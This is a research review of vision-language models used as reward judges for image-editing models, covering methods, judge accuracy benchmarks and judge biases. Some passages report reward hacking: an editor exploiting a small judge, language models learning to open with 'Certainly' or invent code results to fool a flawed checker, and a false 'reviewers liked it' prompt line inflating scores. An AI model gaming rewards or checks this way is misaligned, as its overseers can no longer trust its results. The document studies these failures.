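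When Ahmadi and colleagues added harder requests, such as changing the number of objects or moving them, to the supervised training data, the average fell from 3.88 to 3.32. When they kept the supervised training simple and used both simple and hard requests in a shorter run of reinforcement learning, the average rose to 4.57. The supervised editor often produced at least one correct edit when sampled several times, and reinforcement learning can make such occasional successes more frequent, provided the judge recognises them. Qwen2.5-VL was less reliable for some counting edits, such as reducing six objects to four, and they cite this as one reason EARL remained weaker on hard requests.

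### Sending the judge's answer back into the editor

In NP-Edit (for "No-Pair"), a method by Kumari and colleagues, the VLM answers two yes-or-no questions about each edited picture. The program calculates how a small change in any part of the picture would affect the probability of the right answer, then continues the calculation back through the editor to find how each parameter should change. The editor therefore doesn't have to find a good edit by chance. This training requires access to the VLM's network, which rules out closed models that return only text, and enough memory to keep the VLM on the same hardware as the editor.

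For the first question, which Kumari and colleagues call edit verification, the model judges "if the editing instruction has been executed in the second image". They warn it in the prompt that a failed edit may leave the two images looking identical, in which case the answer is "No". For the second, identity preservation, it judges "if the second image is exactly the same as the first image", ignoring changes that result from the edit. When the edit is a removal, they replace the first question with a simpler one, whether the object is in the picture, and the right answer is "No". An editor trained with this more specific wording was better at removing objects.

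If ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the logits of the two possible answers, the probability of "Yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no))

and the loss when "Yes" is the right answer to both questions is

L = −log p_edit − log p_identity

This is a cross-entropy loss, so its gradient with respect to the gap between the logits is proportional in size to 1 − p. That factor is 0.5 when the VLM gives both answers equal probability and 0.04 when p is 0.96, so an edit that already passes has little effect on the editor. The loss also isn't divided by a standard deviation, which would amplify noise when it was small. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so success on one question can't make up for failure on the other. An unchanged copy with p_identity = 0.99 and p_edit = 0.02 has a loss of 3.92, compared with 0.45 for an edit with 0.8 on both. This matters because the editor spends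 its first 250 training iterations learning to reproduce the source image, before the questions are introduced.

An editor can raise the VLM's probability of "Yes" with patterns that no photograph contains, so Kumari and colleagues add a second loss, called distribution matching, to keep the picture realistic. It compares two networks that both predict the velocity for a noised version of the edited picture. One is the original text-to-image model, which receives a caption of the intended result. The other is trained continually on the editor's latest output. The difference between their predictions indicates how the edited picture should change to look more like what the original model would generate for that caption, and the loss adjusts the editor in that direction.

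NP-Edit also requires an editor that produces a picture in a few steps. In the early steps of a 28-step process, the best guess at the finished picture is still blurred, and the VLM's answers are unreliable. One step is too few for a good picture, so Kumari and colleagues chose four. During training, the editor makes a first guess from pure noise, the program blends this guess with fresh noise at one of three later points in the process, and the editor makes a second guess from the blend. The VLM sees the second guess, and the gradient is calculated back through both.

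### NP-Edit's ablations and its comparison with Flow-GRPO

Kumari and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on GEdit-Bench.

| Training | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NP-Edit | 6.16 | 7.69 | 6.10 |
| Without the identity question | 5.70 | 7.67 | 5.76 |
| Distribution matching only | 4.93 | 7.51 | 4.93 |
| VLM questions only | 2.03 | 3.48 | 1.93 |
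| Supervised training | 3.91 | 5.70 | 3.64 |
| Supervised training, then Flow-GRPO | 4.55 | 5.47 | 4.19 |
| Supervised training, then NP-Edit | 6.08 | 7.83 | 6.06 |

With only the VLM questions, image quality got worse and training eventually diverged. Distribution matching alone did much better, probably because the caption already describes the result. It handled color changes about as well as the full method but failed at removing objects.

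The identity question is also limited because VLMs miss small changes. Kumari and colleagues tried to improve preservation by penalising visual differences between the source and the edit. This kept some edits closer to the source, but the overall score fell to 4.52 and the editor failed completely at tasks such as removal.

The full NP-Edit method scored 6.10, a good result for an editor with 2 billion parameters. Qwen-Image-Edit, which has 20 billion, scored 6.06 when also limited to four steps and 7.36 with its usual 50. NP-Edit needed about three million source images with instructions to reach its score. With 1% of them, it scored 4.66.

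The full NP-Edit recipe beat this version of Flow-GRPO, 6.06 to 4.19, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from differentiating the judge's answer. Both runs started from a supervised editor and used the same VLM and computing budget, but Flow-GRPO's reward was a single written score from 0 to 9 for how well the edit followed the instruction, with no criterion for consistency or realism. NP-Edit had a question about preservation as well as the distribution-matching loss, and distribution matching alone, starting from the text-to-image model, scored 4.93. The supervised editor was also weak, which particularly handicaps Flow-GRPO because it can only choose among the edits it samples. A fairer test would give both methods the same criteria and the same distribution-matching loss.

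### VLM rewards in the editors of 2026

Technical reports for several new editors describe the rewards used in training. In the reports that give details, developers train the editor with the reward models' scores, not their gradients, and pair the VLM with a narrower model for qualities that VLMs judge poorly.

*JoyAI-Image* (2026) trains its editor with DiffusionNFT. Google's Gemini-3-Flash describes the images, then scores execution and consistency. It isn't used to judge naturalness, because VLMs' judgments of it often differ from people's. Instead, Gemini writes a caption of the intended result, and HPSv3, a model of human preferences, scores how well the edited image fits the caption.

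*FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes training with DiffusionNFT and a VLM score computed from token probabilities. For edits to written text, the reward also uses a program that reads the letters and checks their layout, which the report credits with reducing garbled text. The developers concentrate on requests where the average score is satisfactory but the worst edits score badly. The editor can already succeed on these requests but still has failures to learn from, unlike in the groups that UniWorld Edit-R1 discards.

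Alibaba's Qwen team first described its approach in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which mentions rewards for several qualities and reports better texture and consistency in edited images, based on side-by-side examples. A month later, Xu, Gao and colleagues gave more detail in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026). They train with a version of GRPO and use Qwen VLMs fine-tuned on human scores as judges. The reward is an expected score over the tokens 1 to 5. One judge scores how well the edit follows the instruction. A separate face-recognition component checks whether a person still looks the same, because the VLM misses subtle changes in faces. They also select training requests by the range of rewards within each group and adjust the reward weights for different image categories.

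The resulting model has an Elo rating of 1349 in an image-editing arena, 93 points above the model before reinforcement learning. By the standard Elo formula, it would win about 63% of direct comparisons with that earlier model. Training also included a final stage that merged separately trained models for generation and editing, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the judges.

UniWorld Edit-R1 is still used with other judges. *R²LR* (November 2026) applies the Edit-R1 training procedure to edits that copy an object or style from a reference image. The reward comes from a fine-tuned VLM that scores fidelity to the reference, execution, preservation and quality, each with a weight of 0.25.

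## How closely do the judges agree with people, and does closer agreement train a better editor?

Researchers test judges against people in two ways. Some measure the gap between people's grades and the judge's grades for the same edit. Others ask people which of two edits is better and check whether the judge gives that edit the higher score. Training depends mainly on how the judge ranks edits within a group, so comparisons are closer to how the judge is used in training, but grades show more clearly which criterion it gets wrong.

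### FIRM-Bench

In March 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a set of graded edits, FIRM-Bench-Edit, along with their fine-tuned judge, FIRM-Edit-8B. They took requests from existing benchmarks, collected the outputs of current editors, and had experts grade 301 edits for execution and 256 for consistency on a scale of 1 to 5. A judge's mean absolute error is the average distance between its grade and the expert's.

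| Judge | Execution error | Consistency error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| Always answering "4" | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The last row is a baseline that gives every edit the same grade, with its error calculated from the published counts of human grades. Zhao and colleagues say they kept the grades evenly distributed, but only 18 of the 256 consistency grades are a 1 or a 2, so a constant 4 is rarely far off. Every judge in the table beats the baseline on execution. On consistency, GPT-4o (with an error of 1.16) and all six open general-purpose judges in the test do worse than the baseline.

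Consistency is probably harder to judge because the instruction doesn't specify where to look for unwanted changes, which could be anywhere in the picture. By contrast, to check whether the car is red, the judge only has to look at the car. During training, the Qwen3-VL judges also gave higher rewards than FIRM-Edit-8B. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen3-VL judges often missing minor changes.

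Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B into FIRM-Edit-8B reduced the consistency error from 1.12 to 0.73. The source data had few bad edits, so Zhao and colleagues created more by rewriting some instructions to no longer match the pictures.

A judge's average error can be a misleading measure of its value for training. A judge that graded every edit one point too low would have an error of 1 but still rank every group perfectly. A judge that gave every edit a 4 would have a smaller error on consistency but couldn't rank the edits at all.

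### Two benchmarks called EditReward-Bench

Luo and colleagues test rankings directly with EditReward-Bench, which covers 13 kinds of edit and 11 editors. For each request, two experts discussed five edits and ranked them together, with ties allowed. Every pair with a clear winner became a test item, giving 3,072 pairs: 944 for execution, 890 for consistency and 1,238 for overall quality. The judge must give the better edit a higher score, and a tie counts as an error, so a judge can fall below 50% without preferring the worse edits.

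GPT-5 was right on 77.7% of the execution pairs and 66.9% of the consistency pairs, while the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on 54.0% and 43.5%. Luo and colleagues' own EditScore-7B was right on 59.2% and 59.1% with one answer per edit, and on 72.2% and 72.0% with the average of four. Some of that improvement probably comes from breaking ties, since two edits are less likely to have the same average than the same single score.

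*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the other EditReward-Bench, which has 500 groups of edits that three experts graded for instruction following and visual quality. Unrequested changes count against instruction following, so consistency has no separate score. The judge ranks two, three or four edits and gets credit only if every comparison within the set is right. Random answers score 13.8% overall. The best judge was a version of Wu and colleagues' own EditReward, at 38.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 38.0% and GPT-5 at 37.8%. These scores are much lower than those on Luo and colleagues' benchmark, and much of the gap comes from the stricter scoring. GPT-5 was right on 57.5% of the sets of two but only 12.8% of the sets of four.

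Wu and colleagues also measured how much people agree with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality. On an older benchmark, ImagenHub, the correlation between human raters was 0.418. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation with people was 0.416 and EditReward's was 0.362, so the best judge there agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other.

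Wu and colleagues used EditReward, a judge trained on more than 200,000 human preference pairs, to choose training examples rather than as a reward. They fine-tuned the editor Step1X-Edit on the 20,000 examples that EditReward rated highest out of 46,000. The editor's overall score on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.44 to 7.09, compared with 6.78 when they used all 46,000. However, EditReward's training data included edits made for the 606 GEdit-Bench requests, so the benchmark was not fully independent of the judge that picked the examples.

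### Pairs that resemble training

Both of these benchmarks compare edits from different editors. In training, the judge compares one editor's edits for the same request, and these are usually more alike. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduces a benchmark for editors and another for judges. The one for editors, Edit-Compass, has 2,388 requests over 36 kinds of task, some of which require the editor to solve a problem, such as finding the best path, and draw the answer. The one for judges, EditReward-Compass, has 2,251 pairs of edits. To imitate reinforcement learning, its developers generated candidate edits with six editors, adding random noise during generation as in Flow-GRPO. The imitation is only partial, because they used a wider pool of ten editors for tasks that needed reasoning or world knowledge. They kept a pair only if all five annotators agreed on the better edit.

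General-purpose models did better overall on these pairs than the open specialised judges, including those trained on human preferences. The paper attributes this to the specialised judges' difficulty with consistency and perceptual quality in complex edits. A judge trained on one collection of edits may do worse on another.

Ties also affect the agreement rates in *R²LR*'s tests of reference-based edits. Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with people on 39.8% of pairs when matching ties counted as agreement. On pairs where people gave the two edits different scores, it agreed only 24.3% of the time, because it often gave both edits the same scores. The method's own fine-tuned judge agreed with people on 81.1% of those pairs for execution and 74.3% for fidelity to the reference.

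*Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026), which introduces Verifier Edit-R1, reports 82.2% accuracy for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge on an internal benchmark, so the result isn't comparable with the figures above. In one of the paper's comparisons, training on just 10,000 human preference pairs, after a much larger supervised stage, raised accuracy from 73.3% to 78.2%.

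### A judge for small unwanted changes

*PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) concentrates on consistency. Its judge, also called PreserveReward, is meant to notice altered markings or textures on something the user hadn't asked to change. It reads both full images and the instruction, writes its reasoning, and gives a score from 0 to 25.

Two teachers, both slowly updated copies of the judge, help train it. The local teacher receives only matching crops from the source and the edit, so a number plate might fill the whole crop. The joint teacher also receives the full images, which help it determine whether a local change is part of the requested edit. Each teacher calculates how probable each successive word of the judge's evaluation is, given the images it receives, rather than writing its own evaluation. The judge learns to match those probabilities from the full images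 alone, so it doesn't need the crops after training.

The judge also learns from reference scores. If y is the reference score and p(s) is the probability that the judge gives to score s, the loss is

L = Σ p(s) · ((s − y) / 25)²

The loss penalises uncertainty as well as a wrong expected score. If y is 15 and the judge puts half its probability on 10 and half on 20, its expected score is right, but the loss is still 0.04.

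A teacher with a better view can still give a bad score. The program therefore multiplies each probability in the teacher's score distribution by exp(−λ((s − y)/25)²) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It chooses the smallest λ that brings the expected squared error down to 0.01, or a typical error of 2.5 points out of 25. For each batch, it then uses only the teacher whose signal fits better with the loss above, or neither if both conflict with it.

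On the consistency pairs in Luo and colleagues' benchmark, training raised the 9-billion-parameter version's score from 39.8% to 80.6%. The score loss alone raised it to 67.3%, about two thirds of the gain, and the teachers and their safeguards accounted for the rest. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 84.7%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. EditReward-Compass is a more independent test, because most of the 12,231 training examples came from the EditScore project, which also produced Luo and colleagues' benchmark. On EditReward-Compass, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 84.6%, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 81.5%.

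FIRM-Edit-8B was right on only 53.7% of the consistency pairs in Luo and colleagues' benchmark, despite its low error on FIRM-Bench. It has only five possible grades, so it probably often gives both edits in a pair the same one. Such ties add little to average error but count as failures in a comparison.

### Better judges, better editors?

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with three judges. The table compares each judge's average error on FIRM-Bench-Edit with the editor's scores after training.

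| Judge used in training | Judge's error | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.62 | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 8.04 | 8.22 | 7.69 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.90 | 7.94 | 8.16 | 7.65 | 4.28 |

Among the three judges, the smaller the error, the better the editor the judge trained. With only three judges, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The errors of the two Qwen judges differ by 0.03, which is too little on a test of this size to show that either is more accurate. A difference that small also can't explain why training with the larger Qwen judge lowered the ImgEdit score by 0.07 while training with the smaller one left it almost unchanged.

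Training with each of the three judges raised the editor's perceptual quality score by 0.30 or more, although the reward didn't include perceptual quality. Only FIRM-Edit-8B raised the score for semantic consistency, which covers the two criteria that the reward did include. Both general-purpose judges lowered it, so their gains in the overall score came from better-looking pictures. The difference in accuracy between FIRM-Edit-8B and the other judges may well have mattered for semantic consistency.

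In the UniWorld team's experiment, the 32B judge trained a slightly better editor than the 7B one (7.74 against 7.66). With a 3B judge, the editor learned to hack the reward by making edits that strayed from the source image. The spread of rewards shrank early in training with the 3B and 7B judges but stayed wide with the 32B judge. The team concludes that larger judges keep the editor exploring. The hacking could also have caused the narrowing, since an editor that has found one reliable way to get a high reward will produce edits with similar scores.

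The two teams' findings on size are compatible if a larger judge helps only when it is more accurate. UniWorld's judge sizes match those of the Qwen2.5-VL family. On Luo and colleagues' benchmark, that family's accuracy on overall quality rose from 43.2% at 7B to 56.3% at 32B. Zhao and colleagues used the newer Qwen3-VL family, in which the 32B model was no more accurate than the 8B model on their benchmark. But the gain from a larger judge in the UniWorld team's test was only 0.08 and could be partly chance.

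Luo and colleagues trained the editor OmniGen2 with several judges of widely differing accuracy. Its GEdit-Bench score was 6.28 before training. It reached 6.22 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge (43.2% accurate on overall quality), 6.42 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B (62.1%), 6.73 with GPT-4.1 (70.5%), and 6.68 with EditScore-7B averaged over four answers (72.7%). Large differences in accuracy therefore carried over to the editor, but the small difference between GPT-4.1 and EditScore-7B did not. The comparison probably favours GPT-4.1 and EditScore, because EditScore learned from GPT-4.1's VIEScore-style scores and GEdit-Bench also has a GPT model apply VIEScore.

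Luo and colleagues also compared two versions of EditScore-7B, one trained on GPT-4.1's labels and the other on GPT-5's. The two versions were almost equally accurate, judging 63.7% and 63.8% of pairs correctly. The scores from the GPT-4.1 version were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.87 compared with 2.53. It also trained a slightly better editor, which scored 6.38 against 6.29 when rated by GPT-4.1, and 5.83 against 5.77 when rated by GPT-5. Luo and colleagues conclude that reward variance can matter more than accuracy. Stretching the scale alone wouldn't help, because dividing by a group's standard deviation would cancel it out. A wider spread would help if it meant larger gaps between good and bad edits relative to the judge's noise, but the standard deviations don't show whether it did.

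Other choices can matter as much as the judge. With the same EditScore judge, replacing Flow-GRPO with TempFlow-GRPO, a variant that gives some denoising steps more weight, raised OmniGen2's score from 6.68 to 7.21. That gain is about as large as the gap between the worst judge and GPT-4.1 in the previous comparison. The starting editor matters too. In *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which introduces another specialised judge, an editor that already scored 7.46 gained only 0.12. The choice of judge may also affect which edits improve. *RewardHarness* (2026) trained the same small editor with two judges. EditReward led to larger gains in adding and replacing objects, while the RewardHarness judge led to larger gains in adjusting and extracting them and in changing backgrounds.

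Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the accuracy of judges and the quality of the editors they train. They trained Qwen-Image-2.1 with each of seven judges, including two other published ones, RationalRewards and UnifiedReward. GPT-6.1 Sol then scored how well each editor preserved what it should have left unchanged. The scores ran from 0 to 10 on the two GEdit benchmarks and from 1 to 5 on KRIS-Bench, where edits require knowledge and reasoning.

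| Judge used in training | Accuracy on consistency pairs | GEdit-Bench | GEditBench v2 | KRIS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | | 8.86 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 8.99 | 9.02 | 4.07 |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 8.95 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| RationalRewards-8B | 65.4% | 8.47 | 8.29 | 3.33 |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 8.93 | 8.92 | 3.62 |
| UnifiedReward-9B | 59.0% | 8.57 | 8.21 | 3.85 |
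| EditScore-72B | 58.6% | 8.73 | 8.70 | 3.28 |
| FIRM-8B | 53.7% | 8.75 | 8.61 | 3.41 |

The two PreserveReward judges were the most accurate and trained the best editors on all three benchmarks. Among the other five judges, accuracy poorly predicted how well the trained editor performed. RationalRewards was the most accurate of the five but produced the worst editor on GEdit-Bench. EditScore-7B and UnifiedReward were almost equally accurate, but the editor trained with EditScore-7B scored 0.36 higher on GEdit-Bench and 0.23 lower on KRIS-Bench. Training with four of these five judges made the editor worse at preservation on GEdit-Bench.

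A test on a fixed set of pairs may miss the judge's most important errors, because the editor changes during training and can drift toward edits the judge overrates. The results also cover only preservation, since Li and colleagues used preservation scores as the reward and don't report separate scores for execution. An editor that had learned to change images less might also have done well.

### 7.76 or 4.06

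Two papers report conflicting results for the same method on the same editor, and the gap between them is much larger than any of the differences above. The UniWorld team trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 using the judge's expected score, computed from its token probabilities, as the reward, and reached 7.76 on GEdit-Bench. When Zhao and colleagues did the same, the editor's score fell from 7.54 to 4.06.

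| | UniWorld team | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 32B model, expected score without reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, expected score without reasoning |
| Training requests | 27,572, from several sources | 2,400, from ShareGPT-4o-Image |
| Edits per request | 12 | 16 |
| Requirements for each type of edit in the prompt | Yes | Not stated |
| Filtering of uniformly good groups | Yes | Not stated |
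| GEdit-Bench overall | 7.76 | 4.06 |
| ImgEdit | 4.48 | 2.75 |

The benchmark scorer is unlikely to be the cause, since both papers give the same scores for the original editor. Copying isn't a good explanation either, because an editor that returned natural photographs unchanged would keep its perceptual quality high. In this run, perceptual quality fell from 7.86 to 5.05 and semantic consistency fell from 8.15 to 4.08.

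Zhao and colleagues blame the reward, which they describe as noisy and out of line with human preferences. But this kind of score agreed best with people in the UniWorld team's own test, and random errors should mostly cancel out over many edits. The training code probably wasn't the cause, because Zhao and colleagues also used the UniWorld team's framework with their own judge and reached 7.84. The filter, if it was missing, probably wasn't the cause either, because adding it gained the UniWorld team only 0.02.

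The problem is more likely in how the score was calculated. If Zhao and colleagues left out the requirements for each type of edit, the judge had less information for scoring. The program may also have read the probabilities at the wrong position. In the published prompt, the score goes inside a short template, so the program has to read the probabilities exactly where the digit appears. At any other position, the six digits would have tiny, almost meaningless probabilities, but rescaling them to add up to 1 would still produce a normal-looking score. Training could also have become unstable in this one run.

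These are guesses, and neither paper has the information to decide between them. Running the UniWorld team's exact prompts on Zhao and colleagues' requests, and checking the scores against human preferences before training, would show whether the data or the scoring was responsible. Expected scores can work, since the Qwen team used them, with fine-tuned judges, to train Qwen-Image-2.0. The 4.06 result is therefore weak evidence against token-probability scoring in general, though it shows how badly training can go with a judge that performed well in another team's tests.

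### Borrowing rewards from text-to-image models

If editing judges are this unreliable, one alternative is to train without them. In *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (August 2026), Ma, Cheng and colleagues proposed using existing reward models for text-to-image generation. These models score how well a picture fits a caption, or how attractive or realistic it looks, but they don't take the source image as input. An instruction like "Change the car to red" is a poor caption because it leaves out the rest of the picture, such as the street and the driver. Their method, Lever-Edit, first turns the source image and instruction into a description of the finished picture, including what should stay the same.

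A frozen VLM writes the description. Ma and colleagues train only a short sequence of vectors placed before its prompt, using two text-to-image rewards: the human-preference model HPSv3 and RealGen, which emphasises realism. They also train the vectors to reproduce captions from a stronger model, so that the descriptions stay close to the intended edit. They then freeze the vectors and train the editor FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev] on the same two rewards with DiffusionNFT.

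The captions seem to help in judging edits. On Luo and colleagues' EditReward-Bench, HPSv3 with these captions was about nine percentage points more accurate than EditScore at judging execution. HPSv3 became much less accurate on consistency when it was given only the instruction as its caption.

The effect on the editor was much less impressive. Its HPSv3 score rose from 5.27 to 14.98, but a large increase was expected because HPSv3 was one of the training rewards. Its overall score on GEdit-Bench rose only from 5.763 to 5.788. On EditScore, which Ma and colleagues used only for evaluation, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for execution and from 0.87 to 0.93 for consistency. However, an editor trained with the bare instruction as the caption scored higher on execution, at 0.73.

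Ma and colleagues describe the results as competitive with training on editing rewards, but their main results table includes no editor trained that way. In a rough comparison across papers, the same editor gained 0.74 on GEdit-Bench in the UniWorld team's experiment and 0.72 in Luo and colleagues', but 0.025 in Ma and colleagues'. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a caption can't fully specify a person's identity or preserve a picture pixel by pixel. A text-to-image reward could therefore give full marks to a red car on a different street if that street also fitted the description.

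## What sways a judge when the edit has not changed?

A judge can give two equally good red cars different scores because of random error or bias. If the error is random, a second round of scoring could put the other car ahead. A biased judge might consistently give warmer colors higher scores. Both lower the judge's agreement with people, but bias is worse for training because the editor can learn to produce whatever the bias rewards.

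### Noise and bias in training

The score of an edit can be written as

s = q + b + n

where q is the edit's quality, b is the bias from features unrelated to quality, and n is a random error that averages zero. Suppose half of the edits have a warm tint, the tint adds 0.02 to their scores, and the random error has a standard deviation σ of 0.1. In a single comparison, the random error hides the bias. Over N edits, though, the random error in the gap between the two halves' average scores has a standard deviation of only 2σ/√N. That is 0.012 for the 288 edits in one round of UniWorld Edit-R1, and 0.0012 after 100 rounds. The tint still adds 0.02, so training keeps moving the editor toward warm tints.

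*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves an ideal version of this for REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning: reward noise that averages zero leaves the average update unchanged. In practice, noise still slows learning. Suppose a checker marks a language model's answers right or wrong, passes a fraction f⁺ of the wrong ones and fails a fraction f⁻ of the right ones. The average gap in reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

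J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻

According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as J is above zero. With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), by contrast, finds that noise also makes the final model worse. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of language-model training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) attribute much of this disagreement to the training setup. A limited number of steps, or a penalty for moving away from the original model, can turn a delay into a lasting loss of quality. Flow-GRPO uses such a penalty, so random errors in the judge may also reduce an editor's final quality somewhat.

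Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to start their answers with it, and their accuracy stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write something like code with an invented result, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi put the final accuracies at 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. Moderate random errors in the same experiments only delayed learning.

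A judge's bias affects an editor only if it differs between edits in the same group. Adding 0.1 to every score changes nothing, unless some scores reach the top of the scale. *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation* (Liu, Weingord and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and a VLM rated edits from 1 to 7 on twelve factors. The VLM's average was higher on all twelve, by 0.18 points (for how seamlessly the edit blends in) to 1.19 points (for preserving identity). Much of this difference would cancel out in training.

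If the VLM scored different edits almost alike, that error would not cancel out. On edits that change what someone is doing, such as making a boy stretch out his hands, the VLM's average score for following the instruction was 6.957, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Those figures fit 22 scores of 7 and one of 6. People gave the same edits an average of 5.67, with a standard deviation of 1.13, so they saw differences that barely showed in the VLM's scores. The VLM also scored counting edits higher than people did, at 5.20 compared with 3.44, but its averages for that type are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that there were only five such images.

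### The design of EditJudgeBias

A researcher can test a judge for bias directly by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score changes. Huang, Song and Chen did this in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* with EditJudgeBias, a benchmark published in October 2026. It has 1,196 real edits from five earlier benchmarks and 13 cues meant to leave the quality of the edit unchanged.

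One cue swaps the order of two edits in a comparison. Two others add a sentence to the judge's prompt, either claiming that earlier reviewers rated the edit highly or naming the editor that made it. Six alter the edited image as a whole or add something to its frame: more saturation, more brightness, a warm sharpening filter, a watermark, a black border, and a word from the instruction in a band along the top. The remaining four depend on where the edit is: a red box around it, a magnified inset of it, a caption repeating the instruction, and an unrelated sticker placed away from it.

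The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus, and GPT-4o with the VIEScore rubric. Each gave an edit separate ratings from 1 to 10 for instruction adherence (execution), editing quality, and detail preservation (consistency).

A lower score proves a bias only if the cue left the edit as good as before, so Huang and colleagues had three VLMs check this on 110 images per cue. They tested the checkers with images that should pass, which they had only re-saved as JPEGs, and with images that should fail, in which they had blurred the edited region or restored part of the source. Among the cues, only the magnified inset had images that failed significantly more often than the re-saved ones.

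People also checked 30 examples of each of the ten image cues and said whether the cue had changed how well the editor completed the task. For five of the cues, the researchers mixed in re-saved images and hid which cue was which. Only the inset had any failures in this set, two out of 30, or 11 if an answer of "Slightly" counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues therefore leave the inset out of their totals.

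Judges' ratings also vary on their own, so the study compares every shift with two noise floors. The sham floor is how much a judge's ratings change when the image is only re-saved. The retest floor is how much they change when the judge rates the same image again, measured on 200 unaltered samples. A cue counts as exceeding the noise only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its average change, ignoring direction, is above both floors.

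The floors are much higher for Gemini (1.3 to 1.75 points) than for Kimi (0.2 to 0.3 points), although Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. Gemini's sham floor looks too high, because re-saving an image changed its ratings about twice as much as adding saturation did. The Gemini version may have changed between runs, but the researchers could not see exactly which one answered.

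### Which cues moved the scores

Even against these floors, every judge reacted to some cues. Excluding the inset leaves 55 combinations of cue and judge for each rating. About half cleared both floors for instruction adherence, 34 for editing quality, and 32 for detail preservation. The table shows the range of average shifts across the five judges, in points, and whether an editor could produce the cue in its own pixels.

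| Cue | Could an editor produce it? | Instruction adherence | Editing quality | Detail preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that reviewers liked the edit | No | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.41 to +0.62 | +0.21 to +0.69 |
| Name of the editor | No | −0.10 to +0.13 | −0.13 to +0.18 | −0.12 to +0.46 |
| Saturation raised by 20% | Yes | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.17 to +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| Brightness raised by 20% | Yes | −0.11 to +0.08 | −0.25 to −0.17 | −0.32 to −0.09 |
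| Warm sharpening filter | Yes | +0.05 to +0.12 | −0.18 to −0.02 | −0.24 to +0.16 |
| Watermark | Yes | −0.29 to +0.02 | −0.38 to +0.02 | −0.36 to +0.19 |
| Black border | Yes | −0.26 to +0.05 | −0.45 to +0.02 | −1.06 to −0.40 |
| Word along the top | Yes | −0.67 to −0.17 | −1.07 to −0.55 | −0.92 to −0.21 |
| Caption repeating the instruction | Yes | 0.00 to +0.39 | −0.24 to +0.11 | −0.07 to +0.46 |
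| Red box around the edit | Yes | −0.39 to +0.03 | −1.17 to −0.25 | −0.86 to −0.11 |
| Sticker | Yes | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.41 to −0.82 | −1.71 to −0.45 |

The false claim about reviewers was the only cue that raised all three ratings from all five judges. The effect of added saturation never exceeded both floors. The sticker covered at most 4% of the image, yet it changed every rating from every judge more than any of the six cues that altered the whole image or its frame did.

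Some of the drop from the sticker is fair, because a judge that scores preservation should take points off for an object nobody asked for. The people who checked the cues were told to ignore anything added to the picture and consider only whether the requested change was still there. Their answers therefore can't show that the whole picture was equally good, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some penalties may be legitimate. The fall of 0.63 to 1.04 points in instruction adherence is harder to defend. If the instruction was to make a car red, a sticker in the corner of the sky doesn't change how red the car is.

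The direction of these shifts matters for training. The strongest upward shift came from a sentence in the prompt, which the editor doesn't write. None of the image cues in the table raised any judge's editing-quality rating by more than 0.11. Most of the visible cues lowered ratings, so training on these judges would tend to discourage watermarks, borders and stray objects, as most users would want. The main exception was the caption, which raised instruction-adherence ratings by 0.39 under VIEScore and by up to 0.19 with the other judges.

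Some cues are also much more likely than others to arise in training. Any editor varies brightness and color from one attempt to the next, but it would rarely draw a watermark or a red box by accident. The shifts for brightness and color were small, but as the warm tint showed, a small shift can matter if it is consistent and the editor can produce it easily.

### Order and majority opinion in comparisons

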